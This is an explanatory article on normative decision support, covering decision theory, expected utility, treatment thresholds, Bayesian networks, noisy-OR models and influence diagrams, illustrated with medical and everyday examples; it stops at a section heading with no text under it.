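# Bayesian networks and decision theory in normative decision support

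## What is a normative decision-support system?

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person choose among actions. A *normative* one bases its recommendations on decision theory, the mathematical theory of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. It models what the person believes and wants, and recommends the action that is rational given those beliefs and wants. Researchers have built such programs since the 1960s, at first mostly for medicine, where people often have to act before they know the facts.

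*How do physicians decide to treat* uses the example of a doctor whose patient has a sore throat. An antibiotic helps if the infection is streptococcal but otherwise exposes the patient to the drug's harms for no benefit, and the doctor has to choose without being sure of the cause. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) splits any decision of this kind into what the decision maker can do, knows and wants. What the decision maker can do is a list of options. What they know and want have to be expressed as numbers, and much of the theory concerns what those numbers mean and why they should be combined in one particular way.

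### Beliefs as probabilities

Decision analysts treat probability as *subjective*, a measure of how strongly a particular person, with particular information, believes that something is true or will happen. Frequentist statisticians define it as the share of times an event occurs in a long run of repetitions. The difference matters in practice because many of the questions a decision maker faces are about events that don't repeat. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) gives the example of someone discovering room-temperature superconductivity before 2000, to which a subjectivist would assign a probability but a frequentist would not. When data are plentiful, subjectivists and frequentists tend to agree, because after enough tosses of a coin, the counts outweigh the subjectivist's initial belief.

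Subjective probabilities must still be coherent, which means that a person's degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose beliefs break the rules would accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The physicist Richard Cox derived the same rules from general requirements on a numerical measure of belief, without referring to bets.

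The rule that does most of the work in a decision-support system is Bayes's rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after a person learns some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior* probability, before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, after it. In an example from Heckerman, a man hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles from his house. His prior for an earthquake is 0.001. He thinks he would hear such a report with probability 0.2 if there had been an earthquake and 0.00002 if there had not. The overall probability of the report is then 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.00002 × 0.999, or about 0.00022, and the posterior is 0.0002 / 0.00022, or about 0.91. The report is strong evidence because false reports are so rare, even though most earthquakes in his model go unreported.

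### Preferences as utilities

A *utility* is a number for how much a person prefers an outcome. A ranking is not enough for risky choices, because the decision maker also needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure this, using the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. This person compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and p is varied until they are indifferent between the two. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

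The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, and every choice stays the same. Nobody can therefore compare one person's utilities with another's without further assumptions. Two travellers might give identical answers to every question about lotteries even if the scale runs from torture to bliss for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

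The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Decision theory's central principle is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Heckerman observes that people seldom face a series of identical choices, and a patient decides about an operation once, so a better average over the long run is a weak reason to follow the principle.

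### What the axioms prove

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), supplied a defence that does not lean on repetition. They laid down conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among lotteries and derived the principle from them. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out there are four:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
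- *Transitivity.* Someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that the person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance.
- *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, whatever the person gets the rest of the time, provided it is the same in both cases.

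The usual argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. A person who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small payment for A, ending up with A again but less money. Most people who doubt continuity because they say they would never risk death for ten dollars would still accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

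The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which that person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Heckerman's proof uses a slightly different list of axioms. By continuity, each prize is as good as some lottery between the best prize and the worst. Replacing every prize in an option with its equivalent lottery produces a lottery over lotteries, which the laws of probability reduce to a single chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise. The person prefers whichever option then has the larger chance of the best prize. That chance is Σ pᵢuᵢ, where pᵢ is the original probability of prize i and uᵢ is the chance of the best prize in the lottery that replaced it. The probability uᵢ is the utility of prize i, so the sum is the option's expected utility.

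Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but a doctor treating a sore throat is not given the probabilities of its possible causes. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended their result to such cases. In his framework, a person chooses among *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage kept an ordering axiom like the one above and added others. The *sure-thing principle* requires that states in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect the choice between them. The ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state in which they occur, and which of two events a person would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Two further, more technical axioms require that the person is not indifferent to everything and that states can be divided finely enough. From preferences that satisfy all these axioms, Savage derived a unique probability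 function for the person's beliefs and a utility function, such that the person's choices maximise expected utility.

These theorems concern consistency, and people sometimes take them to establish more than they do. Encyclopedia.com's article *Decision Theory* separates the argument into stating the axioms, arguing that rationality demands them, and proving that preferences which obey them have an expected-utility form. Only the proof is mathematics, and some people reject the independence or continuity axiom after thinking it over. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that people whose preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility do not necessarily have the beliefs and utilities in that representation, just as a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller but is still a machine. They conclude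 that the theorems cannot justify the principle of maximising expected utility.

Their objection applies most strongly to attempts to infer beliefs from choices. A decision-support system usually elicits beliefs directly, so it needs only a more modest result. If a person accepts the axioms for the decision at hand and stands by the model's probabilities and utilities, then rejecting the recommended action contradicts what they have already accepted. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the real problem resembles a choice among lotteries. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, which "may or may not be cogent". The axioms also do not test whether beliefs are accurate, so a badly informed person can be perfectly coherent and receive poor advice. Even a well-informed person can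 choose well and be unlucky, which is why decision analysts distinguish a good decision from a good outcome.

### Advising people who do not follow the theory

Decision theory is used here as a *normative* theory, which concerns how people should choose. A *descriptive* theory concerns how they do choose, and psychologists have found that people systematically depart from the axioms. In *Decision Theory and Decision Analysis*, Drużdżel compares the two kinds of theory to traffic laws and the behaviour of drivers. Biased judgement does not invalidate the axioms, just as speeding does not invalidate a speed limit. Henrion and colleagues see biased judgement as the main reason to want a normative aid, much as people want calculators because they are weak at mental arithmetic.

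The meaning of a third word, *prescriptive*, has shifted. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) uses it as a synonym for normative. Many later writers reserve it for the practical work of helping people with limited time and fallible judgement come closer to the norm. *Decision analysis*, the profession that developed in the 1960s to apply decision theory to real problems, is prescriptive in this later sense.

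A normative decision-support system uses a method that Henrion and colleagues call "divide and conquer". The analyst splits the question of whether a patient should have an operation into smaller ones: how likely the disease is, how often the operation succeeds when the disease is present, and how the patient would rate ten years with pain against eight without. The system then uses decision theory to combine the answers. This process still relies on human judgement, but applies it to questions that people can answer better.

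The method assumes that people can identify relevant information but are bad at combining it. Drużdżel cites a comparison from the University of Oregon's psychology department, where the admissions committee's assessments of students correlated 0.19 with the ratings faculty gave them two to five years later. A statistically fitted formula reached 0.38, and a crude one with weights of plus and minus one reached 0.48. The committee's correlation probably understates its skill, since the study could follow only students it had admitted. The result supports mechanical combination in general, of which expected utility is one kind.

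This division of labour separates a normative system from a conventional *expert system*, a program that performs at a specialist's level within a narrow field. Builders of conventional expert systems try to reproduce the specialist's conclusions, and so they also reproduce the specialist's mistakes. The builder of a normative system takes component judgements from the same specialist but combines them mathematically, so the system's advice can be better than what the specialist would have given unaided. Heckerman adds that the demand for coherence exposes flaws in an expert's reasoning, much as writing a program exposes errors in an algorithm. However, if the specialist is wrong about how common a disease is, that error carries through to the recommendation.

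A decision-support program needs both knowledge of its field and a rule for getting from its model to a recommendation. Holtzman and Breese (1985), in *Exact Reasoning About Uncertainty*, point out that any program that recommends actions contains such a rule, whether or not its builders wrote it down. They call the rule an "action axiom" and argue that the builders should make it explicit so that the user can approve or reject it. Their example, RACHEL, helped infertile couples choose a treatment. The program first modeled the couple's preferences, then built a probability model of how each treatment might turn out. After it produced a recommendation, the couple could change the model and solve it again.

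### Whether to treat: a worked example

The sore-throat decision is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. There are four possible outcomes, and *The threshold model revisited* gives each a utility: U₁ for treating a sick patient, U₂ for treating a healthy one, U₃ for leaving a sick patient untreated and U₄ for leaving a healthy one alone. Then

EU(treat) = p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂

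EU(do not treat) = p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

Write B for the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, U₁ − U₃, and H for the harm of treating someone who does not, U₄ − U₂. The two expected utilities are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives the *treatment threshold*:

p* = H / (H + B)

The doctor should treat only when the probability of disease is above p*. Suppose that treatment gains 8 units when the disease is present and loses 2 when it is absent. The threshold is then 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, treating is worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1 unit more than waiting, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably not ill. A program that acted on the most likely diagnosis would wrongly withhold treatment in this case.

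A second patient has the same probability of 0.3 but reacts badly to the drug, losing a further 4 units from taking it, whether ill or not. The benefit falls to 4, the harm rises to 6, and the threshold becomes 0.6. Treating this patient is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 units, so the doctor should withhold the drug. The evidence and diagnosis are the same for both patients but the right actions are opposite, so work on the probability alone could not have settled the decision.

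The formula also shows that the doctor needs to know only the ratio of benefit to harm, not each utility. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* similarly notes that an analysis with four utilities is equivalent to one with a single threshold.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold in 1975. In a second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of testing first, which yields two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. The original formula accounts for uncertainty about the diagnosis but not about whether the treatment will work. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) accounts for both. In the first patient's case, if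 the drug works only half the time and otherwise leaves a sick patient as before, the expected benefit drops from 8 to 4 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1/3.

### From Bayesian diagnosis to rules and back

Probability was the first tool researchers tried for computer diagnosis. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed it in 1959, in 1961 Homer Warner built a program to diagnose heart disease, and in 1968 Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett added decisions about tests and treatments.

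The obstacle was the number of probabilities required. With n possible diseases that can occur together and m findings, each present or absent, a fully general model needs 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) probabilities for the findings alone. For ten diseases and twenty findings, that is more than a billion. The early builders therefore assumed that a patient has exactly one of the diseases, and that the findings are independent of one another once the disease is known. These assumptions reduce the same problem to 209 numbers. The simplification was crude, but it could work very well. Henrion and colleagues report that a program by Tim de Dombal's group averaged over 90 percent accuracy in diagnosing acute abdominal pain, compared with 65 to 80 percent for expert physicians.

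Enthusiasm nevertheless faded in the early 1970s. Many of the programs were awkward to use and fitted poorly into a doctor's working day. Critics also attacked the independence assumption, and they had good reason to. Heckerman cites a study in which accuracy fell as the number of findings grew, because findings that tend to occur together violated the assumption. Most researchers believed that the only alternative was to specify a billion probabilities, which was impossible.

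A rule-based expert system stores knowledge as statements such as "if these findings, then this conclusion", each with a number for its strength. MYCIN, a program for bacterial infections, used *certainty factors* between −1 and 1, and PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral deposits, used quantities closer to probabilities. Rules resembled the way experts talk, and a builder could apparently add or delete one without changing the rest. Both programs' developers meant their numbers to approximate a probabilistic ideal that they thought could not be achieved.

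During the 1980s, the approximations turned out to have problems of their own. MYCIN had no prior probabilities, so in effect it treated all infections as equally common. This can be a serious error because disease frequencies differ by orders of magnitude: mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare, yet the two can look alike in a lymph-node biopsy. Rule-based systems also handle competing explanations poorly. If someone is sneezing, the cause could be a cold or an allergy, and seeing a cat should make a cold less likely. This inference follows automatically from Bayes's rule, but a rule-based system needs a special patch to make it. Heckerman also found that certainty factors can rest on independence assumptions that are harder to see, and stronger, than those of the simple Bayesian programs researchers had abandoned as unrealistic.

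Probability came back into use because of models that need more than 209 numbers but fewer than a billion. In 1981 the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem in which an expert can state which quantities depend on which. During the 1980s researchers in artificial intelligence developed its purely probabilistic part, the Bayesian network, in which the expert assumes independence only where it seems true.

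## Why represent the uncertainty as a Bayesian network?

To rank actions by expected utility, a program needs the probability of each outcome given what the user has observed. All such probabilities can be computed from the *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every combination of values that the variables can take. For example, the probability of a cold given sneezing is the total probability of the combinations that include both, divided by the total for those that include sneezing. But twenty yes/no variables have 2²⁰ combinations, so a full table needs 1,048,575 numbers (the last one follows from the others, because they sum to 1). A Bayesian network specifies a joint distribution with far fewer numbers by using an expert's knowledge of which variables do not directly depend on one another.

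### How the network factorises the distribution

The chain rule of probability holds for any variables in any order:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

By itself it saves nothing, since with twenty yes/no variables the last factor alone needs 524,288 numbers. The saving comes from *conditional independence*. A is conditionally independent of B given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning B leaves the probability of A unchanged:

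P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a stock whose value tomorrow depends on its value yesterday only through its value today. Someone who knows today's value can therefore ignore yesterday's when predicting tomorrow's.

The builder of a network puts the variables in an order and draws an arrow into each one from the earlier variables that bear on it directly, which are its *parents*. Given its parents, a variable is conditionally independent of all the other earlier ones, so each factor in the chain rule shrinks:

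P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Each factor is one conditional probability table. A yes/no variable with k yes/no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. If each of the twenty variables has at most three parents, each table needs at most 8 numbers and the whole network at most 160. The saving disappears if every variable is directly linked to every other.

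Besides being compact, the factorisation guarantees coherence. Henrion and colleagues point out that if the graph has no directed cycles, the product of the tables is always a complete and consistent joint distribution, whatever probabilities the expert enters. The expert can therefore fill in one table at a time without checking it against the rest. By contrast, the builders of PROSPECTOR, a mineral-exploration program, could assign numbers that contradicted one another. Arrows usually run from cause to effect because experts find that direction natural, but the factorisation does not require it.

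### Reading independence from the graph

Variables that have no arrow between them can still be informative about each other, and the pattern of arrows determines when. In a chain such as yesterday's price → today's price → tomorrow's price, the two ends are dependent until someone observes the middle. The same is true of two effects of a common cause. Two symptoms of one disease tend to occur together, but once a patient is known to have the disease, one symptom may give no further information about the other. Two causes of a common effect, by contrast, are independent at first and become dependent once someone observes the effect or one of its consequences. Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm applies these rules to every path in a network to find which variables cannot matter to a given question, in time proportional to the network's size.

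An arrow only allows direct dependence between two variables, whereas a missing arrow rules it out, so the missing arrows are the network's substantive claims. In an example from Shachter, the accepted model of contract bidding implied that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its competitors' bids. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake, after oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast. It had gone unnoticed in the mathematics for years, but in a graph it is one wrongly placed arrow. In the corrected model, the contract's value influences every bid, so winning suggests that the winner has overestimated the value, which economists call the winner's curse.

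A false independence claim can also reveal a missing variable. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013), a 1980s paper put online in 2013, describes a 30-variable network for root disorders of apple trees. A plant pathologist first drew arrows from weather records to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of cold damage in the region. The pathologist then realised that the damage and the reports would still be dependent given the weather records, because the network lacked a variable for the actual cold stress in the region. Adding that variable restored the independence and made the probabilities easier to assess.

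### Reasoning in both directions

Once the tables are filled in, a program can enter evidence at any node and compute the probability of any other. Suppose that a cold and an allergy attack are independent, that each has probability 0.1, that each makes a person sneeze with probability 0.9 regardless of the other, and that nothing else causes sneezing. A person with both does not sneeze only if neither condition causes a sneeze, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the probability of sneezing is 0.99.

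Prediction runs along the arrows. The overall probability of sneezing is the sum over the three ways it can come about:

P(sneezing) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.1719

Diagnosis runs against them. The two terms that include a cold add up to 0.0909, so

P(cold | sneezing) = 0.0909 / 0.1719 ≈ 0.53

Now the person learns that they are having an allergy attack. Only the combinations with an allergy remain, and

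P(cold | sneezing, allergy) = 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.081) ≈ 0.11

The allergy accounts for the sneezing, so the probability of a cold falls almost to where it started. Researchers call this *explaining away*. If the person had instead ruled out an allergy, a cold would have become certain.

The effect can pass through several variables in a network. Henrion and Drużdżel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people about a man who sneezes in a stranger's house, sees paw prints on the furniture and then hears a small dog bark. Most people worked out that the bark should make a cold more likely. The dog explains the paw prints, so there is less reason to believe that a cat is present. An allergy is then a less likely cause of the sneezing, which makes a cold more likely. With the paper's probabilities, the chance of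 a cold is 0.52 after the sneeze, about 0.27 after the paw prints and 0.44 after the bark.

Henrion and Drużdżel also worked out exactly when explaining away happens. For two independent causes A and B of an observed effect, learning of one lowers the probability of the other if

P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | A only) × P(effect | B only)

In the sneezing example, the left side is 0.99 × 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9. The inequality can also go the other way. Fire needs both flammable material and an ignition source, so someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material should become more confident that there was an ignition source.

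### The noisy-OR

Even in a sparse network, a variable with many parents has a large table. The table for an effect with ten yes/no causes needs 1,024 numbers. Often, though, the causes act as the cold and the allergy did, and a formula called the *noisy-OR* can replace the table.

Let pᵢ be the probability that cause i, if present, produces the effect on its own, and suppose that each cause succeeds or fails independently of the others. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails. Cause i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms, and

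P(effect | causes present) = 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over the causes that are present. Ten causes now need ten numbers. To allow for causes outside the model, the builder adds a *leak* probability p₀ that the effect occurs without any of the listed causes:

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π (1 − pᵢ)

Henrion compared the noisy-OR with probabilities that the plant pathologist had already given in full. The pathologist put the chance of late-season growth in an apple tree at 0.1 normally, 0.6 after a warm autumn and 0.8 after late pruning. The last two figures include the background chance of 0.1, so its effect has to be divided out of each. For a warm autumn and late pruning together, the formula then gives 1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 0.91, close to the pathologist's 0.9. The noisy-OR would have needed four numbers instead of eight. For another symptom,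 with four levels of severity and three causes, an extended noisy-OR needed 10 numbers instead of 54 and again came close to the direct assessments. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Middleton and Henrion, 2013) used the same extension, called the noisy-MAX, in a large medical network.

The formula depends on its assumption and would badly misrepresent the fire, where neither cause has any effect without the other. When the assumption holds, the formula also simplifies diagnosis, because the causes stay independent if the effect is observed to be absent. This is because the probability that they all fail to produce the effect is a product with one factor for each cause. Agosta (2013) analyses this independence in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions*.

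### How other ways of handling uncertainty compare

In the 1980s the Bayesian network had several rivals. MYCIN used certainty factors, which give two rules that support the same conclusion with strengths x and y a combined strength of x + y − xy. *Dempster-Shafer theory* assigns weight to sets of hypotheses as well as single ones, so someone who has no idea which of two diseases a patient has can put all the weight on the pair. *Fuzzy set theory* deals with vague terms such as "tall". *Naive Bayes*, the method the early programs used, treats findings as independent given the disease. It is itself a very simple Bayesian network, with one arrow from the disease to each finding.

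Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, note that methods for representing uncertainty start from different ideas of what it is. Probability measures degree of belief, fuzzy sets measure vagueness, and Dempster-Shafer theory measures the support that evidence gives. A method designed for vagueness has not failed merely because its numbers differ from probabilities. In decision support, however, the methods have to do the same job, so researchers can test whether the choice of method changes the conclusions.

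*Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 2013) reports 1986 tests of six methods of uncertain inference on 36 small sets of rules. For many combinations of input probabilities, Wise compared each method's answers with those of *minimum cross-entropy* updating, which changes the prior distribution as little as possible to fit the new information. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement, 0 was as good as random guessing and −1 was the worst possible. All six methods did well on some problems, so each method's lowest average score on any rule set was more informative. This was 0.643 for a version of probability that assumed conditional independence, 0.517 for MYCIN's method and 0.011 for a modified MYCIN. The other three, which included PROSPECTOR's method and fuzzy sets, sometimes did no better than guessing.

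The modified MYCIN shows how hard such methods are to repair. MYCIN ignored evidence against a rule's condition, and when a condition had several parts, it used only the weakest one. The modification fixed only the first fault. Because the two faults had partly cancelled each other out, the modified version did much worse than the original on some rule sets. Wise's benchmark is probabilistic, so the study measures how well each method approximates probability and cannot show that probability is the right standard.

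*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013) reports a more realistic test, run in 1988 with Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph-node diseases. Heckerman gave the same probabilities, all from one expert pathologist, to three methods: naive Bayes, an "odds-likelihood" method closely related to certainty factors, and a simple method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory. A junior pathologist recorded the features of 26 biopsies, and Heckerman dropped two because the expert found their recorded features confusing. The expert then rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10.

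Heckerman also measured how much the errors would harm a patient. The expert rated, in *micromorts* (one-in-a-million chances of death), how bad it would be to have each disease and receive each possible diagnosis. A method's loss is how much worse its diagnoses were, on average, than the best ones according to the expert's own probabilities.

| Method | Expert's rating (0–10) | Average loss (micromorts) |
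|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.52 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 |

The Dempster-Shafer method's extra loss is equivalent to about a 1 in 100 risk of death. This is weak evidence against Dempster-Shafer theory itself, because Heckerman's group devised the method when they knew little about the subject. The method counted the prior probabilities repeatedly and could not lower the belief assigned to a disease when a finding ruled it out.

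The odds-likelihood method had a subtler fault. It assumes that findings are independent among patients who have a disease and also among those who do not, and the second assumption usually fails when there are more than two diseases. Suppose three equally common diseases produce a finding with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. After ten such independent findings, Bayes's rule gives the first disease a probability of about 0.95. The odds-likelihood method gives it about 0.57, because the findings also favour the second disease over the average of its rivals. In five of the 24 cases, however, the expert preferred the odds-likelihood answer. Some findings in those cases were dependent, so naive Bayes counted the same evidence twice and became overconfident, while the odds-likelihood method's underconfidence offset this error by chance. A network addresses the cause of the overconfidence by including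 arrows between dependent findings.

### When the choice of method matters little

Naive Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had the same loss despite their different ratings, because they led to the same diagnoses. Choosing the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead of the most probable one reduced naive Bayes's loss by only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, at least 95 percent of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so a better method could improve little. Heckerman warns against extending this finding to other fields.

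Interactions between pieces of evidence also matter. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, Wise, Perrin and colleagues (2013) adjusted the parameters of several methods to fit 109 small problems as closely as possible. Each problem had two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. After tuning, MYCIN's method, PROSPECTOR's method and a plain linear equation all had an average error of about 0.048. All three in effect added up the contributions of the evidence, and their errors grew when the two pieces interacted. A model with a separate probability for each combination of evidence had an error of 0.006.

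Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, taught 60 volunteers to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure, then had them build expert systems using six methods, with ten volunteers per method. When both readings were normal or both were high, every method was right 84 to 93 percent of the time. People are most likely to want help when the evidence conflicts, but when one reading was high and the other normal, accuracy fell to 31 percent with a descendant of MYCIN's method and 26 percent with PROSPECTOR's, compared with 53 to 74 percent for the others. The machine usually failed only when both readings were high, and volunteers using the two rule-based methods had overstated how strongly one high reading indicated failure.

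These experiments support reasoning with probabilities and show that ignoring dependence can make results worse, but none of them tests a large Bayesian network against alternative methods. The case for the network also depends on what a decision maker needs to do with the answers.

### What makes the network suit decision support

A program needs probabilities to calculate expected utilities, but a certainty factor measures a change in belief. By MYCIN's definition, a factor of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.55 if the prior was 0.1 and 0.8 if the prior was 0.6, so a doctor must know the prior to compare the factor with a treatment threshold. In 1986 Wise noted that the non-probabilistic methods had no agreed rule for turning their numbers into a decision.

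A network's posterior probabilities can be used directly in the decision calculation. Suppose a treatment for one of the two causes in the sneezing example is worthwhile if the probability of that cause is above 0.2. After the sneeze, the probability is 0.53, so the person should take the treatment. Once the other cause is confirmed, it falls to 0.11, and they should not. A program that could not explain away the first cause would still recommend the treatment.

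The network also keeps beliefs separate from preferences. Two patients with the same findings can share one network and differ only in their utilities, as the two patients with sore throats did. A specialist can check the probabilities without knowing what a patient wants, and the patient needs no medical knowledge to state preferences. A rule that goes directly from findings to a treatment mixes someone else's preferences with the facts.

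Engineers can use the same network to answer questions its builder did not plan for. Shachter describes a model of a security system with two sensors and a shared power supply, in which a fire or earthquake can disable several parts at once. The model can be used to predict whether the system will keep working, to work out which part has failed, or to decide whether a new design needs a spare part. Rules that run from symptoms to faults support only the diagnosis. Henrion and colleagues note that such rules also go out of date more easily, because the meaning of a symptom changes whenever one of its possible causes becomes more common. In a network that runs from causes to effects, the builder needs to change only the prior for that cause.

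### Is the computation feasible?

The best-known objection to Bayesian networks is that they can be too slow. To answer a question exactly, a program has to sum the joint distribution over every variable that is neither observed nor asked about. Good algorithms sum out one variable at a time, using only the tables that contain that variable. In a chain A → B → C → D of yes/no variables, the program sums out A to get the probabilities of B, then sums out B to get those of C, and so on, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the chain. In a graph with many interlocking loops, summing out a variable joins its neighbours into one larger table. The work grows exponentially with the graph's *treewidth*, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree.

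In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Inference is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a coin toss, each condition becomes a node that depends on a few tosses, and a final node is true exactly when all the conditions hold, so its probability is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities to within a fixed error is NP-hard in general.

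These results concern the worst case, and many practical networks are much easier. But Provan (2013), in *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, found exact inference impractical on a full liver-disease network with 448 nodes and over 900 arrows. Provan instead used parts of the network with 42 to 245 nodes, adjusting the leak probabilities to account for the missing diseases. The difficulty also comes from the problem itself, so any method that gives correct answers for every such distribution faces it. The rule-based programs avoided it by computing something else. A builder who needs speed can simplify the graph or accept an approximation, and still knows which exact answer is being approximated.

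### Is a simpler model enough?

Sometimes naive Bayes is enough, as de Dombal's program for abdominal pain had already suggested. In Heckerman's comparison, perfecting Pathfinder's probabilities and dependencies could have saved at most 811 micromorts per case, based on the expert's utilities. That is small compared with the harm of the diseases, but it is still about a 1 in 1,200 risk of death, and Heckerman later found that modelling the dependencies was worth the extra work.

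Provan describes how leaving intermediate states out of a network can distort its probabilities. Acute gastritis can cause anaemia, which in turn causes pale skin and a low red-cell count. If gastritis causes anaemia half the time, a model that omits anaemia and treats the two findings as independent will apply that one-in-two chance twice, halving the probability that a patient with gastritis has both. Including intermediate states can also reduce the number of probabilities, since a state with m diseases above it and n findings below needs m + n link probabilities instead of m × n. But these probabilities are harder to assess, because doctors rarely observe the intermediate states directly. Adding such detail to the medical knowledge base behind Provan's network took two person-years.

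Henrion and colleagues advise builders to ask whether a refinement is likely to change the recommended decision. If treatment is the better choice above a probability of 0.2, a simple model that gives 0.9 when the correct probability is 0.6 still leads to the right decision. A model that gives 0.25 when the correct probability is 0.15 leads to unwarranted treatment, although its error is much smaller.

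## How are decisions and utilities added to the network?

A Bayesian network for sore throats can give the probability that the infection is streptococcal, but it doesn't include the antibiotic or the patient's dislike of side effects. So far the options and utilities have been outside the network, in a treatment threshold, which is enough for a single choice between two actions. If the doctor can also order a test and then choose a treatment based on the result, it is easier to put the choices and preferences in the graph itself. An *influence diagram* does this by adding two kinds of node to a Bayesian network.

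### Nodes and arrows

An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three types of node:

- *Chance nodes*, usually ovals, stand for uncertain quantities. Each has a conditional probability table, as in a Bayesian network.
- *Decision nodes*, usually rectangles, stand for choices. Each has a list of options but no probabilities, because the decision maker controls it.
- *Utility nodes*, usually diamonds, hold the decision maker's preferences. Each gives a number for every combination of its parents' states, and none has children.

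Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy explain in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* that an arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities vary with the parent, which may be a decision. For example, the chance of recovery varies with the treatment. An arrow into a utility node means that the utility varies with the parent. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information arc*, means that the decision maker will know the parent's state when choosing.

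Information arcs, the arrows into a decision, show only what the decision maker will have observed. They are easy to misread as showing what the decision depends on, but Shachter points out that a good decision depends on everything in the diagram. In one of Shachter's examples, someone sees a weather forecast before choosing a holiday activity. The arrows run from the weather to the forecast and from the forecast to the activity. Although the weather comes before the activity in the graph, the holidaymaker does not know it when choosing, because no arrow runs directly from the weather to the activity. Adding that arrow would mean the holidaymaker knew the actual weather before choosing.

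A choice is a decision node if it belongs to the decision maker the network is built for, and a chance node if it belongs to someone else. A patient deciding about a screening test would draw the later treatment as a decision node, but a health service deciding whether to offer the test would draw it as a chance node because someone else chooses the treatment. Jensen and Nielsen (2013), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, similarly model an opponent's moves in poker as chance nodes, whose probability tables hold the player's beliefs about how the opponent plays.

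### The order of decisions

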